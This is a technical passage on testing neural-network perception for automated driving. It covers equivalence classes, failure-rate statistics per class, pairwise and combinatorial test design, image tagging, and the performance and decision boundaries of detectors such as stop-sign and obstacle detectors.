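In Cheng and Yan's example, a network detects vehicles ahead in daylight but misses a white lorry in heavy snow. The developers could split the "vehicle ahead" category into white and non-white vehicles, and add a category for snow. The next tests would include a white vehicle without snow and a dark vehicle in snow, to find out which condition causes the failure.

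Refining the class after a surprising failure improves the tests, but it doesn't make the car safer. Cheng and Yan treat the undetected lorry as a case in which the function is correct and the class is too coarse. But for anyone in the car, the detector has failed whichever class the lorry belongs to. A developer who refines the class should also have to retrain the network or exclude driving in heavy snow.

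Refinement can also become too easy, because Cheng and Yan prove that adding a category that separates the new test from all the old ones always restores agreement. If every awkward image gets its own class, the classes no longer predict anything. To avoid this, Cheng and Yan require a minimum distance between a cut and the nearest tests. For numerical inputs, their software also moves the new test step by step towards each of its nearest neighbours until the verdict changes, and uses the shortest distance moved to place the cut.

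They tried the software on two small networks that control a car, neither of which processes images. The lane-keeping network calculates a steering angle from six numbers, such as sideways speed and position in the lane. Two inputs counted as equivalent if they led to the same one of five steering commands. Each input began as a single interval, and the software cut it whenever two tests disagreed:

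| Tests so far | Sideways speed | Turning rate | Position in lane | Angle to lane | Previous steering | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 14 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 80,000 | 41 | 22 | 18 | 15 | 16 | 3 |

Cheng and Yan say growth slowed after the first tests because most new cases agreed with existing ones. It is at least as likely that many new cases fell into classes with no earlier test to contradict. By the end, the intervals formed 11.7 million combinations, so at least 99% of the classes contained no test at all.

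The classes also depended on the order in which the software tried the inputs. After 1,000 tests, sideways speed had 28 intervals if it was tried first and only one if it was tried last. The final classes are therefore one of many divisions that fit the tests.

The process would be even harder for a pedestrian detector, which makes errors in almost every class. If it misses 10% of the people in a class and the misses are independent, the probability that all tests give the same result is only 35% for ten tests and 0.5% for 50. Developers who split a class whenever results differ would never finish. They would do better to split it only when a describable group within it has a clearly different miss rate.

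### Classes from the network's own computation

People may group images in ways that have little to do with how a network processes them. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) therefore derives equivalence classes from the network itself. The method is intended for obstacle detection for driverless freight trains.

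An image with a million pixel values is a point in a space with a million dimensions. The straight line between two such points consists of blends of the two images, from 100% of one to 100% of the other. Peleska's group put two images in the same class if a chain of such lines connects them without the network's answer changing anywhere along the way. They describe each layer of the network as a mathematical function to work out where the answer changes. The procedure has two phases, followed by a statistical estimate:

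1. Run the network on the training and validation images, and sort them by its answer and by whether the answer is right. Missed obstacles form groups of their own.
2. Within each group, check whether a straight line connects an image to one in an existing class without a change in the answer. If not, start a new class.
3. Repeat the check with new images. Any image that fits no existing class starts another one.
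4. Estimate how likely a random image is to fall into each class, and how likely it is to fall into a class that nobody has seen yet.

The probability of missing an obstacle is then approximately

*p*(miss) ≈ Σ *p*(class) + *p*(unseen),

where the sum runs over all known classes of missed obstacles. Adding the whole of *p*(unseen) is cautious, because it treats every image from an unknown class as a missed obstacle.

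*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) estimates that term using the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to get every type of coupon at least once. If a class accounts for one image in 1,000, the chance that 3,000 random images include none from that class is 0.999^3000, or 5%. The later report replaces the coupon calculation with simulations, which are easier when the classes differ in frequency.

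No public collection of images of railway obstacles existed, so Peleska's group tested the method on handwritten digits. They treated 0, 1 and 2 as three kinds of obstacle and 3 to 9 as "no obstacle". Apart from a dozen misclassified images, the 60,000 training images fell into five classes, two for the digit 1 and one each for 0, 2 and "no obstacle". These classes are little more than a list of the network's possible answers, so they are almost no help to a tester in choosing images.

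Each class is uniform because its definition includes whether the network's answer is right. But this brings back the problem that Hamlet and Taylor described, because the tester has to run the network on an image and know the correct answer before assigning the image to a class, and doing so already tests the image. The classes therefore cannot replace testing, although they can still help to estimate how much remains unseen.

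The definition also depends on blended images that no camera would record. The midpoint between a photograph of a lorry and one of a pedestrian is a mixture of both, and nobody can say what the correct output for it would be. Two ordinary photographs may end up in different classes only because the network's output changes somewhere in the blends between them.

The network missed obstacles in six of the 60,000 training images (0.01%) and 52 of the 10,000 test images (0.52%). Classes formed mainly from training images are therefore a poor guide to how often the network fails on new ones. Results on handwritten digits also cannot support the conclusion by Peleska's group that the network is suitable for the sensor system of a freight train. Even the computing time for real images is uncertain. Sorting the "no obstacle" digits alone took more than three hours on one processor core, and a full-HD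 colour frame has about 7,900 times as many pixel values as a digit, which has 784.

### Measuring an error rate in each class

What remains useful is the class as a group of images in which to measure how often the detector fails. The tester no longer has to assume that the members behave alike, but needs many of them. If *n* random members of a class produce no failure, Chen and his co-workers give 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) as the upper limit for the failure rate with 95% confidence:

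| Tests in the class, all passed | Upper limit for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single representative therefore provides almost no evidence about its class. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that even passing one test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program as a whole fails less than about once in 25 uses. Real detectors also fail some tests, which increases the number of tests needed. Peleska's group calculate that it takes 367,702 images to show with 99.9% confidence that a detector's true error rate is no more than 0.1 percentage points above an estimate of about 4%.

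The limits in the table hold only if the images are a random sample of the class. A thousand night-time pedestrians from one well-lit shopping street are a poor sample of "pedestrian at night", however well the detector does on them. Since nobody can list every detail that matters, Abrecht and her co-authors recommend recording in many real situations, so that unspecified details vary naturally. A test track or a simulator is less suitable because it contains mainly the variation that someone thought to include.

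Separate rates also solve the problem that Wiesbrock illustrated with cats and dogs, where overall accuracy depended on the mix of test images. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in dry daylight and 30% at night in rain. A test set with equal numbers of both gives an overall miss rate of 16%. If only 5% of the pedestrians the car meets are out at night in rain, the rate on the road is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. The developer can recalculate this figure for a rainier city without running the detector again. The developer should still report the 30% alongside any average, because it may be a good reason not to let the car drive at night in rain at all.

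To measure rare classes well, a tester has to give up proportional allocation, which guarantees results at least as good as random testing. Under proportional allocation, a situation that makes up 0.1% of driving would get one test in 1,000, which is far too few if a miss could kill someone. Hamlet and Taylor criticize classes but consider them the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to show up in ordinary use. A tester can therefore collect several hundred examples of a child running out between parked cars, as long as the overall average weights them by how often that situation occurs in driving.

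Dividing classes further quickly increases the number of test images needed. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes at least 299 images per class, so dividing "pedestrian at night" into dark and light clothing raises the minimum from 299 to 598. Dividing both of those classes into rain and dry weather raises it to 1,196.

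## How many combinations of conditions must be tested?

Splitting one class of images doubles the number of test images, and real conditions multiply faster still. Hawkins lists six conditions under which the stop-sign detector has to meet its performance requirement:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
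| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

Together, the six conditions allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One of Hawkins's data requirements is that the dataset include samples of "each viable combination". His example dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, or an average of roughly 1,200 per class, which is too few for even one image of each combination.

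### From a tree to a table of pairs

The classification tree method, which Klaus Grimm and Matthias Grochtmann developed in 1993, gives testers an orderly way to write down and combine such conditions. The tester first lists the aspects of the input that matter and divides each into classes that do not overlap. The tree for the stop-sign example starts from "stop sign in view" and branches into weather, lighting and the state of the sign. Weather branches into rain and fog, and each into its four levels. The tester then builds each test case by picking exactly one class for every condition.

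Four tests are enough to use every class once, because no condition has more than four classes. Testing every combination takes 1,728 tests. The method leaves the choice between these extremes to the tester, and it has no rule for deciding which aspects belong in the tree. Wiesbrock also considers an ODD too complex for tree-like structures. He points to ontologies, which describe concepts and the relations between them, as a more general alternative.

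Combinatorial testing offers a systematic choice between the extremes. The t-way coverage of a test set is the share of all combinations of values of any *t* conditions that occur in at least one test. With *t* = 2, or pairwise coverage, the set needs a test with high rain and high fog, one with high rain and darkness, and so on for every pair of values. A single test covers 15 pairs at once, because six conditions form 15 pairs. For the stop sign, the numbers are:

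| *t* | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 4 |
| 2 | 183 | 16 |
| 3 | 847 | At least 64 |
| 6 | 1,728 | 1,728 |

Pairwise coverage cannot take fewer than 16 tests, because rain and fog alone form 16 pairs. Sixteen are also enough, as this table shows. For any two columns, every pair of values occurs in at least one row:

| Test | Rain | Fog | Glare | Light | Hidden | Damage |
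|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None | Normal | 10% | Severe |
| 2 | None | Low | 0° | Bright | 50% | None |
| 3 | None | Medium | 30° | Dark | None | Minor |
| 4 | None | High | 60° | Normal | None | Minor |
| 5 | Low | None | 0° | Dark | None | Minor |
| 6 | Low | Low | 30° | Normal | 10% | Severe |
| 7 | Low | Medium | 60° | Bright | 10% | None |
| 8 | Low | High | None | Bright | 50% | Severe |
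| 9 | Medium | None | 30° | Bright | 50% | Minor |
| 10 | Medium | Low | 60° | Dark | None | Severe |
| 11 | Medium | Medium | None | Normal | 50% | None |
| 12 | Medium | High | 0° | Dark | 10% | Minor |
| 13 | High | None | 60° | Dark | 50% | None |
| 14 | High | Low | None | Dark | None | Minor |
| 15 | High | Medium | 0° | Normal | 10% | Severe |
| 16 | High | High | 30° | Bright | None | None |

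The table covers at most 320 of the 847 triples. For example, it doesn't include a half-hidden sign in high fog and darkness. Hawkins's team added images of a similar combination, a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, after experts identified it as especially difficult.

### Impossible combinations

Some combinations cannot occur. For example, if glare comes only from the sun, there is none in the dark, and tests 3, 5, 10, 12 and 13 describe impossible scenes. Deleting these tests would leave some combinations of rain and fog untested, because each is the only test with its particular levels of both. Instead, the tester gives the rule "if dark, then no glare" to a program that builds a new table that follows it.

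The rule removes three of the 183 pairs and 432 of the 1,728 full combinations, but it raises the minimum number of tests from 16 to at least 18. At least six tests must have no glare: four in darkness, one for each level of rain, and one each in normal and bright light. Each of the three glare angles also needs four tests, one for each level of rain, which adds 12.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, built such rules into a test generator for a camera system that detects vehicles ahead. They used six conditions: the weather, the shape of the road, the number of lanes, the lane the car is in, and whether there is a vehicle ahead or an oncoming one. This part of their pairwise table has one impossible cell:

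| | Car in first lane | Car in second lane |
|---|---|---|
| **Road with one lane** | Recorded image | Impossible |
| **Road with two lanes** | Recorded image | Generated image |

The generator started from five recorded images and added six synthetic ones, which brought coverage of the 69 possible pairs to 100%.

A wrong exclusion rule is hard to notice afterwards because the coverage figure would still be 100%. For example, oncoming headlights also cause glare, so the rule about darkness would remove a dangerous night-time scene from the stop-sign tests. Somebody who knows the roads should therefore review every exclusion.

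### Why one image per combination is not enough

Each combination is a separate class, so each again requires 59 independent samples without a miss to support a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Testing all 1,728 combinations therefore requires 59 × 1,728 = 101,952 samples.

Even this figure is too low. A detector that misses only 1% of signs has a 55% chance of getting through 59 samples without a miss, so it would miss at least one sign in about 770 of the combinations. After one miss, the tester needs 93 samples instead of 59 to support the same claim.

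The 95% confidence also applies to each combination separately. If the detector missed exactly 5% of signs in every combination, about 84 of the 1,728 would still pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all the combinations together, the tester would need to test 204 samples of each without a miss, or 352,512 in total.

At the speed and frame rate of the earlier stop-sign example, a car records 53 video frames over the last 80 metres, so two approaches yield more than the 59 images needed. But successive frames are not independent, because the same branch or low sun can affect all of them.

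Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ),

where *n* is the number of frames, *m* the number of frames per approach, and ρ the correlation between the results of two frames from the same approach. With ρ = 0.9, the 106 frames from two approaches are worth about as much as two independent images. The tester should therefore count approaches to different signs, and not frames.

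Collecting the samples on the road would take a very long time. A car that encounters 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles would have to drive about 510,000 miles to make 101,952 approaches, even if every combination were equally common. If a combination occurs at only one sign in 100,000, finding 59 examples of it would take almost 30 million miles.

Covering every pair of conditions takes fewer samples. With 59 independent samples for each of the 16 tests in the table, every pair has at least 59 samples, and the total is 944. Varying the remaining conditions within each pair would be better still. In the table, medium rain and high fog always occur with darkness, a glare angle of 0° and a slightly damaged sign that is 10% hidden. Repeating that scene 59 times would not test other signs in the same weather.

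The claim also becomes weaker, because it is about the average miss rate across all full combinations that contain a given pair. High rain with high fog, for example, occurs in 108 full combinations. If the detector always failed in one of them and never in the others, its miss rate for the pair would be only 0.9% in an evenly mixed sample.

### Bosch's test sets

*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020), from the car supplier Bosch, tries the method on perception data. Its first example is a child crossing the road at an intersection in front of an approaching car. Experts described the scene with ten conditions. Seven concern the surroundings, such as the time of day, the sky and the street surface. The other three are the person's age group, their contrast with the background, and whether they are walking,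 jogging or cycling.

The ten conditions allow 11,520 combinations. A rule that wet or icy streets always reflect light reduces these to 9,216. PICT, a free program from Microsoft, covered all 321 possible pairs with 21 tests, all triples with 73 and all groups of four with 210.

The team already had eight scenarios, which covered 175 of the pairs (54.5%). PICT can build on existing tests, and it covered the remaining pairs with 15 more scenarios. Extending an existing test set is probably the most practical use of the method, because a developer with thousands of recordings mainly needs to know what to record next.

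A second example shows how slowly pairwise test sets grow. A model of roads and lanes with 15 conditions had 1.8 trillion combinations, and 420 tests covered every pair. Adding road friction with four levels quadrupled the number of combinations, but PICT still produced a set of 420 tests when it started from scratch. When the team kept the old tests, which all assumed normal friction, it had to add 63 more.

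Gladisch and colleagues also compared the 21 tests for the first example with random selection. On average, 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs and 50 missed about three, while 100 usually missed none. Combinatorial testing therefore needed about 80 fewer tests in this small example. The difference should be larger on real roads, because the random selection made every value about equally likely, whereas a car collecting data records far fewer icy nights than dry afternoons.

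The team then measured the coverage of two public datasets. Neither had detailed records of weather or light, so the team used the labels for objects and surfaces instead. They counted a label, such as "bus" or "tunnel", as present in an image if it covered at least 50 pixels. A pair of labels has four combinations, since each can be present or absent.

| Dataset | Images | Pairs to cover | Coverage |
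|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| A2D2, from Audi | 10,557 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

In the Cityscapes training data, three of the 34 labels never change: those for the recording car, the area outside the region of interest, and licence plates. These three account for about 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs, so most of the gap has little to do with the variety of traffic scenes. The absence of tunnels from the validation images matters more.

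High coverage would not prove much either. A dataset recorded entirely in sunshine could reach 100% on this measure, because weather is not among the labels. Gladisch and colleagues also did not run a perception network on any of their test sets, so their experiments show that pairwise sets are small and easy to extend, but not that they reveal more failures than other sets of the same size.

### Counting more than one image

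In the Bosch analysis, a single image is enough to cover a pair. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem with quantitative projection coverage, which sets a minimum number of images for each combination. For a chosen *k*, the measure looks at every group of *k* conditions and every possible combination *c* of their values:

coverage = Σ min(*n*(*c*), *w*(*c*)) / Σ *w*(*c*).

Here *n*(*c*) is the number of images with combination *c*, and *w*(*c*) is the required number. Images beyond the required number do not raise the coverage, so extra images of sunny afternoons cannot make up for missing images of rainy nights.

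Experts give each value a weight, and the number of images required for a combination, *w*(*c*), is usually the product of its values' weights. If heavy rain has a weight of 3 and darkness a weight of 2, the test set needs six images with both. The weights express importance and have no statistical basis. A tester who wants evidence of a miss rate could set every *w*(*c*) to 59 and count only independent scenes.

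Counting only pairs keeps the measure manageable. Twenty conditions with three values each have about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. The calculation assumes the experts chose largely independent conditions, and it does not cover conditions they left out.

### Covering arrays in simulation

A simulator can produce any combination of conditions. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) used one to test a car that relied on a camera and a detection network. In the test, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. Sixteen conditions could vary, including the models and colours of five cars, the colours of the pedestrian's clothes, fog, and walking speed.

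These conditions have 31 billion combinations. A covering array, a compact set of tests with full t-way coverage, included all 2,562 pairs in 47 simulations. The researchers looked for borderline cases, in which the car barely hits or barely avoids something. After running the 47 simulations, they used another 153 to vary the positions and speeds, starting with the most promising case. If 50 attempts on a case failed, they moved to the next best one.

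Over 20 trials, this two-stage method found closer calls than 200 purely random simulations did, and it worked best when an optimisation algorithm guided the second stage. The comparison does not isolate the covering array's contribution. The improvement may come from concentrating on promising cases, which a tester could also do after 47 random simulations. The comparison also does not test whether simulated failures occur on real roads.

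### Letting a model tag the images

Recorded images count towards coverage only if someone has noted the conditions in them, and often no one has. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 647 papers that introduced real-world driving datasets. Researchers cannot easily search these datasets for night-time city driving or rare weather, because there is no common, structured way of recording such details. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) compares urban datasets with ODD descriptions and notes that some ODD elements are harder to find in existing data than others.

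Vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text, can now do much of this tagging. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset on lane-keeping systems, used GPT-4o to describe the weather and other features of driving videos. Its tags agreed with those of human annotators more than 95% of the time. *M4World* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL in a fully automatic process to tag the weather and time of day from the first frame of each clip. These tags are for training a video generator, where an occasional wrong tag does little harm.

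Wrong tags distort a coverage table most for rare conditions. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 images show dense fog. A model tags 95 of them correctly but also tags 1% of the other images as dense fog, which adds 999 false entries. The table then counts 1,094 images of dense fog, of which fewer than one in ten are correct. Errors also accumulate when images are tagged for several conditions. If each of six tags is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, only 74% of images have all six right.

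People can correct many of the model's tagging errors with little effort by checking only the images in the rare cells. They would find images wrongly placed in those cells, but not foggy images that the model had tagged as clear. The tester also has to define the values precisely. "Rainy" is too coarse for a table with four levels of rain, and neither a person nor a model can apply "medium" consistently without a description or examples.

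### Do failures come from only a few factors?

Pairwise testing is based on the assumption that one or two particular conditions are enough to cause most failures. The evidence for this comes from conventional software. Gladisch and colleagues cite case studies of spacecraft and medical programs in which many errors had one cause or two interacting causes. Tuncali and colleagues cite research in which testing combinations of two to four conditions could find more than 90% of software failures.

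Faults in ordinary code can be expected to depend on only a few conditions, because a program reaches a faulty line when a few "if" conditions are true together, and programmers rarely write rules that depend on six at once. In a neural network, however, the whole image can influence the output, and performance often declines gradually as conditions get worse.

Pairwise tests can be misleading even if the conditions do not interact, because detection can decline gradually as conditions are added. Suppose that rain, fog and darkness each reduce the share of signs found to 90%, independently of one another. The detector finds 81% of signs under any two of these conditions and 73% under all three. If the pass mark is 80%, it passes every test with two conditions but fails with all three.

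The average result may still be predictable. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tested five networks, including one that classifies German traffic signs and one that detects objects in driving images. In the main experiment, they altered the inputs in three ways, such as blurring or darkening an image, each at five strengths. They trained a statistical model on the results of the 90 tests with one or two alterations to predict the results of the 125 tests with three.

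The predicted accuracy was off by less than 7% in aggregate, but where all three alterations were strong, the error reached almost 11 percentage points, which is large for a requirement of 95%. The researchers warn that the method can fail when three alterations together have an effect that no pair reveals, and they recommend running some of the three-way tests as a check.

Arif and colleagues provide the best evidence for the premise so far, but it supports only part of the premise. They show that tests with one or two alterations can help estimate average accuracy under three or four, but not that a network that passes tests with fewer alterations will also pass those with more. In their data, accuracy tended to fall as they combined more alterations.

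Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, looked at individual failures, and their results are less favourable to pairwise testing. They tested four models that answer questions about photographs, so the findings may not carry over to driving. For each of 1,500 questions, they altered both the photograph and the wording, using 400 combinations of alteration type and strength. They then selected the questions that a model still answered correctly when only the photograph or only the wording changed. The two best models answered 26% and 29% of these questions wrongly in at least one of the 400 combinations.

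With a budget of 25 tests per question, the strategies found very different shares of the vulnerable questions:

| Choice of 25 tests | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| Random | 40–46% |
| Pairwise covering array | 51–57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 61–68% |
| Combinations on which other models had failed most | 66–80% |

The pairwise arrays did better than random choice but missed almost half of the vulnerable questions. The arrays spread the tests evenly, but the failures clustered at particular types and strengths.

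The failures also clustered on particular questions. For the two best models, questions with two or more failures were about five times as common as they would have been if all questions had been equally prone to failure. A detector's failures could plausibly cluster on particular signs in the same way. In rain and darkness, it may recognize one stop sign but miss another that has a red shop front behind it. The table of conditions has no column for such details, which is another reason to test each pair of conditions on many different signs.

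A developer could therefore treat pairwise coverage as a minimum and use the remaining tests where failures seem most likely. Of 2,000 independent approaches to stop signs, for example, 944 could provide 59 samples for every pair, and the other 1,056 could provide 59 samples of each of 17 further combinations. The developer could choose these from the strongest levels of rain, fog and glare, from the experts' list of difficult scenes, and from the combinations in which earlier versions of the detector missed the most signs.

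## Where are the boundaries of a perception function?

"High fog" in a table of conditions is only the densest fog that somebody thought to list. The detector may start to fail well before that level or long after it, and boundary value analysis is supposed to find out where. For the collision warning this was easy, because the rule *d* ≤ 3*v* fixed both where the warning had to begin and where the output of a correct program changed. For a perception component, a tester has to look for three different boundaries:

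| Boundary | Where it lies | Example for a stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Declared limit | At a value that a requirement names | 80 metres |
| Performance limit | Where measured performance falls below the requirement | Recall drops below 95% beyond 65 metres |
| Decision boundary | Where the output changes for one particular input | The confidence for one faded sign crosses 0.5 at 48 metres |

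Only the 80-metre figure comes from Hawkins; the other two distances are invented. This detector finds too few of the signs between 65 and 80 metres away. Its developers can either improve it or lower the declared limit to 65 metres and make the car drive more slowly.

The performance limit summarises many decision boundaries. Suppose the detector first detects each of 100 signs at some distance and keeps detecting it as the car comes closer. The performance limit is the greatest distance at which recall is at least 95%, so it is the sixth-shortest of the 100 distances. The faded sign is one of the five with shorter distances. Developers can lengthen all these distances without retraining the network by lowering the confidence threshold, though this reduces precision somewhat.

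### Both sides of a declared limit

The classical way to check an 80-metre limit is to test at 79, 80 and 81 metres. At 79 metres, a missed sign counts as a failure. At 81 metres, the requirement no longer applies, so neither a detection nor a miss is wrong, but measuring recall there is still useful. If recall is 96% at 79 metres and 60% at 81, a slightly dirty lens may be enough to move the drop inside the limit.

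The requirement also averages over the whole range, which can hide a failure at its edge. In the earlier example of an approach, a detector that misses the first two of the 53 frames still finds the sign in 96% of them. It could therefore pass without ever finding a sign more than 77 metres away. A tester can prevent this by measuring recall separately for a narrow band, such as 75 to 80 metres.

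Errors in measuring the distance to a sign, for example from the satellite positions of the car and the sign, make it uncertain whether a sign near the boundary is inside it. If the error has a standard deviation of one metre, a sign recorded at 79.5 metres has a 31% chance of being more than 80 metres away. At a recorded 78 metres, the chance is only 2%. "Just inside" therefore has to mean about two metres inside, or the tester will blame the detector for missing signs that were out of range. Qualcomm's occlusion test cases at 69.9% and 70.1% have the same problem, but worse, because annotators must guess how much of a body is hidden.

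A detector usually gets worse gradually, so neighbouring values would be less informative than they are for ordinary code even if measurements were perfect. If recall falls from 95% at 79 metres to 94% at 81 metres, a tester needs about 6,400 signs at each distance for an 80% chance of confirming the difference. Wider steps, such as 60, 80 and 100 metres, give much more information for the same effort.

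The guide by Hawkins includes a simple version of boundary testing. Its verification data contains additional images at the extremes of the listed ranges, which for the stop sign would include signs that are 50% hidden. These images cover the inner side of each limit. But some ranges end in a word instead of a number, and testers cannot check conditions just beyond "high" rain until the term is defined, for instance in millimetres per hour.

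### How much haze can the detector tolerate?

To find a performance limit, Hawkins turns to a method that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, developed for image classifiers. It adds artificial haze to each test image by mixing every pixel with a fixed haze colour:

*x′* = (1 − ε) · *x* + ε · *C*.

Here *x* is the original pixel, *C* is the haze colour, and ε is the haze level from 0 (no change) to 1 (a uniform block of colour). Suppose a sign has a background brightness of 0.2 and a letter brightness of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. White haze at a level of 0.5 changes these to 0.6 and 0.95, which halves the contrast from 0.7 to 0.35.

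The method then searches for the haze level at which each image fails:

1. Check that the network classifies the original image correctly. If it doesn't, record a limit of 0.
2. Add haze at a level of 0.5 and run the network again.
3. If the answer is still right, continue in the upper half of the range; if it is wrong, continue in the lower half.
4. Keep halving the range until it is narrower than 0.002, which takes nine steps.

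Plotting the share of images that the network still classifies correctly at each haze level gives an accuracy curve. A curve of this kind gives the limit that Hawkins reports for the chosen model, which is a mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

A haze level is not a fog density, though. Unlike real fog, the formula takes the same share of contrast from near and distant objects. By the 5% definition of visibility, a level of 0.5 corresponds to these conditions:

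| Distance to the sign | Visibility at which half the contrast remains |
|---|---|
| 80 m | 346 m |
| 20 m | 86 m |
| 12 m | About 50 m |

In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a sign therefore keeps at least half its contrast only within about 12 metres. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 22.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², so the haze result does not support driving at that speed in such fog. The detector may tolerate more haze on nearby signs because they are larger in the image, but a test would have to vary haze and distance together to show this. The robustness requirement covers fog up to "high" without giving a number, so nobody can tell whether a haze level of 0.5 satisfies it.

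It is also unclear which network the result describes. The guide calls it "Model 3b" and says that its detector uses YOLO, a family of networks that draw boxes around objects. Paterson and colleagues also have a model 3B, but it only classifies small pictures of seven German speed-limit signs, and they report its accuracy, not its mean average precision. The shared name suggests that the haze curve may illustrate the method without being evidence about a real stop-sign detector.

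The experiments with the speed-limit signs show why a developer should measure the limit and not rely on performance in clear images. No single model was best in all conditions. Model 3A was slightly more accurate than 3B without haze, at 98.8% against 98.4%, but 3B was better above a haze level of about 0.7. Among the simpler networks, the most accurate one on clear images fell behind others after even a little haze. 3B also did better than 3A when the images had increased contrast instead of haze.

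Haze seemed to have almost no effect on the classification of one of the seven signs, a speed limit, because both models also gave that label to a uniform block of haze colour. They therefore gave the correct answer even when the sign had disappeared. A tester who looked only at this class would conclude that the network could read signs through any haze. Including images without a sign would expose the mistake.

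### More than one limit

Halving the range works only if a detector that fails on an image at one haze level also fails at every higher level. Suppose a detector finds a sign at levels from 0 to 0.2, misses it between 0.2 and 0.3, finds it again up to 0.6 and misses it above that. The search starts at 0.5, where the detector finds the sign, so it continues upwards and reports a limit of 0.6 without testing any level between 0.2 and 0.3.

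Similar gaps are plausible for other conditions. A camera may miss a pedestrian in the dark and in glare but detect one at light levels in between. A detector may fail on a distant sign because it appears small and on a very close one because part of it lies outside the image. Lowering the light level or increasing the distance step by step until the first failure finds only one end of the usable range.

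A tester can reduce the danger by first trying evenly spaced levels and then halving the ranges in which the answer changes. Twenty-one levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, would reveal the gap in the example but could miss a narrower one. Paterson and colleagues also use formal verification, which checks every haze level in a range by treating the network as a set of mathematical constraints. On 30 images for each of two small networks, it gave the same limits as the halving search. This is some evidence against hidden gaps, but only for simple networks with accuracies of 82% and 85%. Formal verification is slow and works only for certain kinds of network and image change.

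Conditions can also move one another's limits. Suppose a detector needs a contrast of at least 0.3 to find a sign. By day the sign has a contrast of 0.6, and at dusk it has 0.4:

| Light | Contrast without haze | Contrast at a haze level of 0.4 | Highest haze level at which the detector works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Dusk | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The detector works at dusk without haze and by day at a haze level of 0.4, but fails at dusk with that much haze. A tester who increased the haze only in daylight images would report a limit of 0.5, twice the limit at dusk. The boundary slopes, as it did for the collision warning, so the tester has to measure the haze limit at several light levels. Pairwise tests can show that a combination fails, but not how far the limit has moved.

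The limit is also uncertain because it is estimated from a sample. If mean average precision falls from 0.92 at a haze level of 0.4 to 0.88 at 0.6, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.01, the haze level at which it crosses 0.9 could lie between about 0.4 and 0.6. A careful developer would declare the lower value as the limit.

### Pairs that straddle a failure

To study a decision boundary, a tester needs two similar inputs with different outcomes. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, built a program called DeepJanus that searches for such pairs. They applied it to a classifier of handwritten digits and to a simulated car that steers by camera. The search works as follows:

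1. Describe each input by a few adjustable points. These points shape the strokes of a digit or the centre line of a road.
2. Choose inputs that the system handles correctly. Copy each one and move a point in the copy, which gives a pair.
3. Run the system on both members and score them, with negative scores for failures. A digit's score is the network's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any other. A road's score is half the lane width minus the car's distance from the middle of the lane, at the worst moment of the drive.
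4. Prefer pairs in which one member succeeds and the other fails, or nearly fails. Also prefer pairs whose members resemble each other but differ from the pairs already found.
5. Store each pair that straddles the boundary. If it closely resembles a stored pair, keep only the one whose members are more alike.
6. Move more points and repeat, for 4,000 rounds with digits and 100 with roads.

For example, if the network gives a drawn 5 a confidence of 0.55 for "5" and 0.40 for "6", the score is 0.15. After a small change to the lower curve, the confidences might be 0.46 and 0.49, which gives a score of −0.03. The two drawings then form a pair on either side of the boundary.

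Riccio and Tonella ran the search on a good and a poor version of each system, then checked whether the failing inputs were valid. A digit was invalid if the person checking it did not read it as the original digit. A road was invalid if it had a bend tighter than US design guidelines allow. The minimum radius at 15 miles per hour (24 km/h) is 47 feet (14 metres).

| System under test | Failing inputs checked | Invalid |
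|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 99.1% accuracy | 90 | 21 (23%) |
| Digit classifier, 84.3% accuracy | 90 | 8 (9%) |
| Steering network trained on 30 varied roads | 142 | 141 (99%) |
| Steering network trained on one winding road | 229 | 173 (76%) |

A high share of invalid inputs is a good sign here, because it means the search had to leave the valid range to make the system fail. The better steering network left its lane on only one valid road, whose tightest bend had a radius just 11 centimetres above the minimum. The poorer network failed on 56 valid roads, which its developers would need to investigate.

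The digit results are less reassuring, because people could read 69 of the 90 digits that even the classifier with 99.1% accuracy got wrong. High accuracy on a test set therefore did not keep the boundary out of the range of valid inputs. These counts rest on one person's opinion of each digit.

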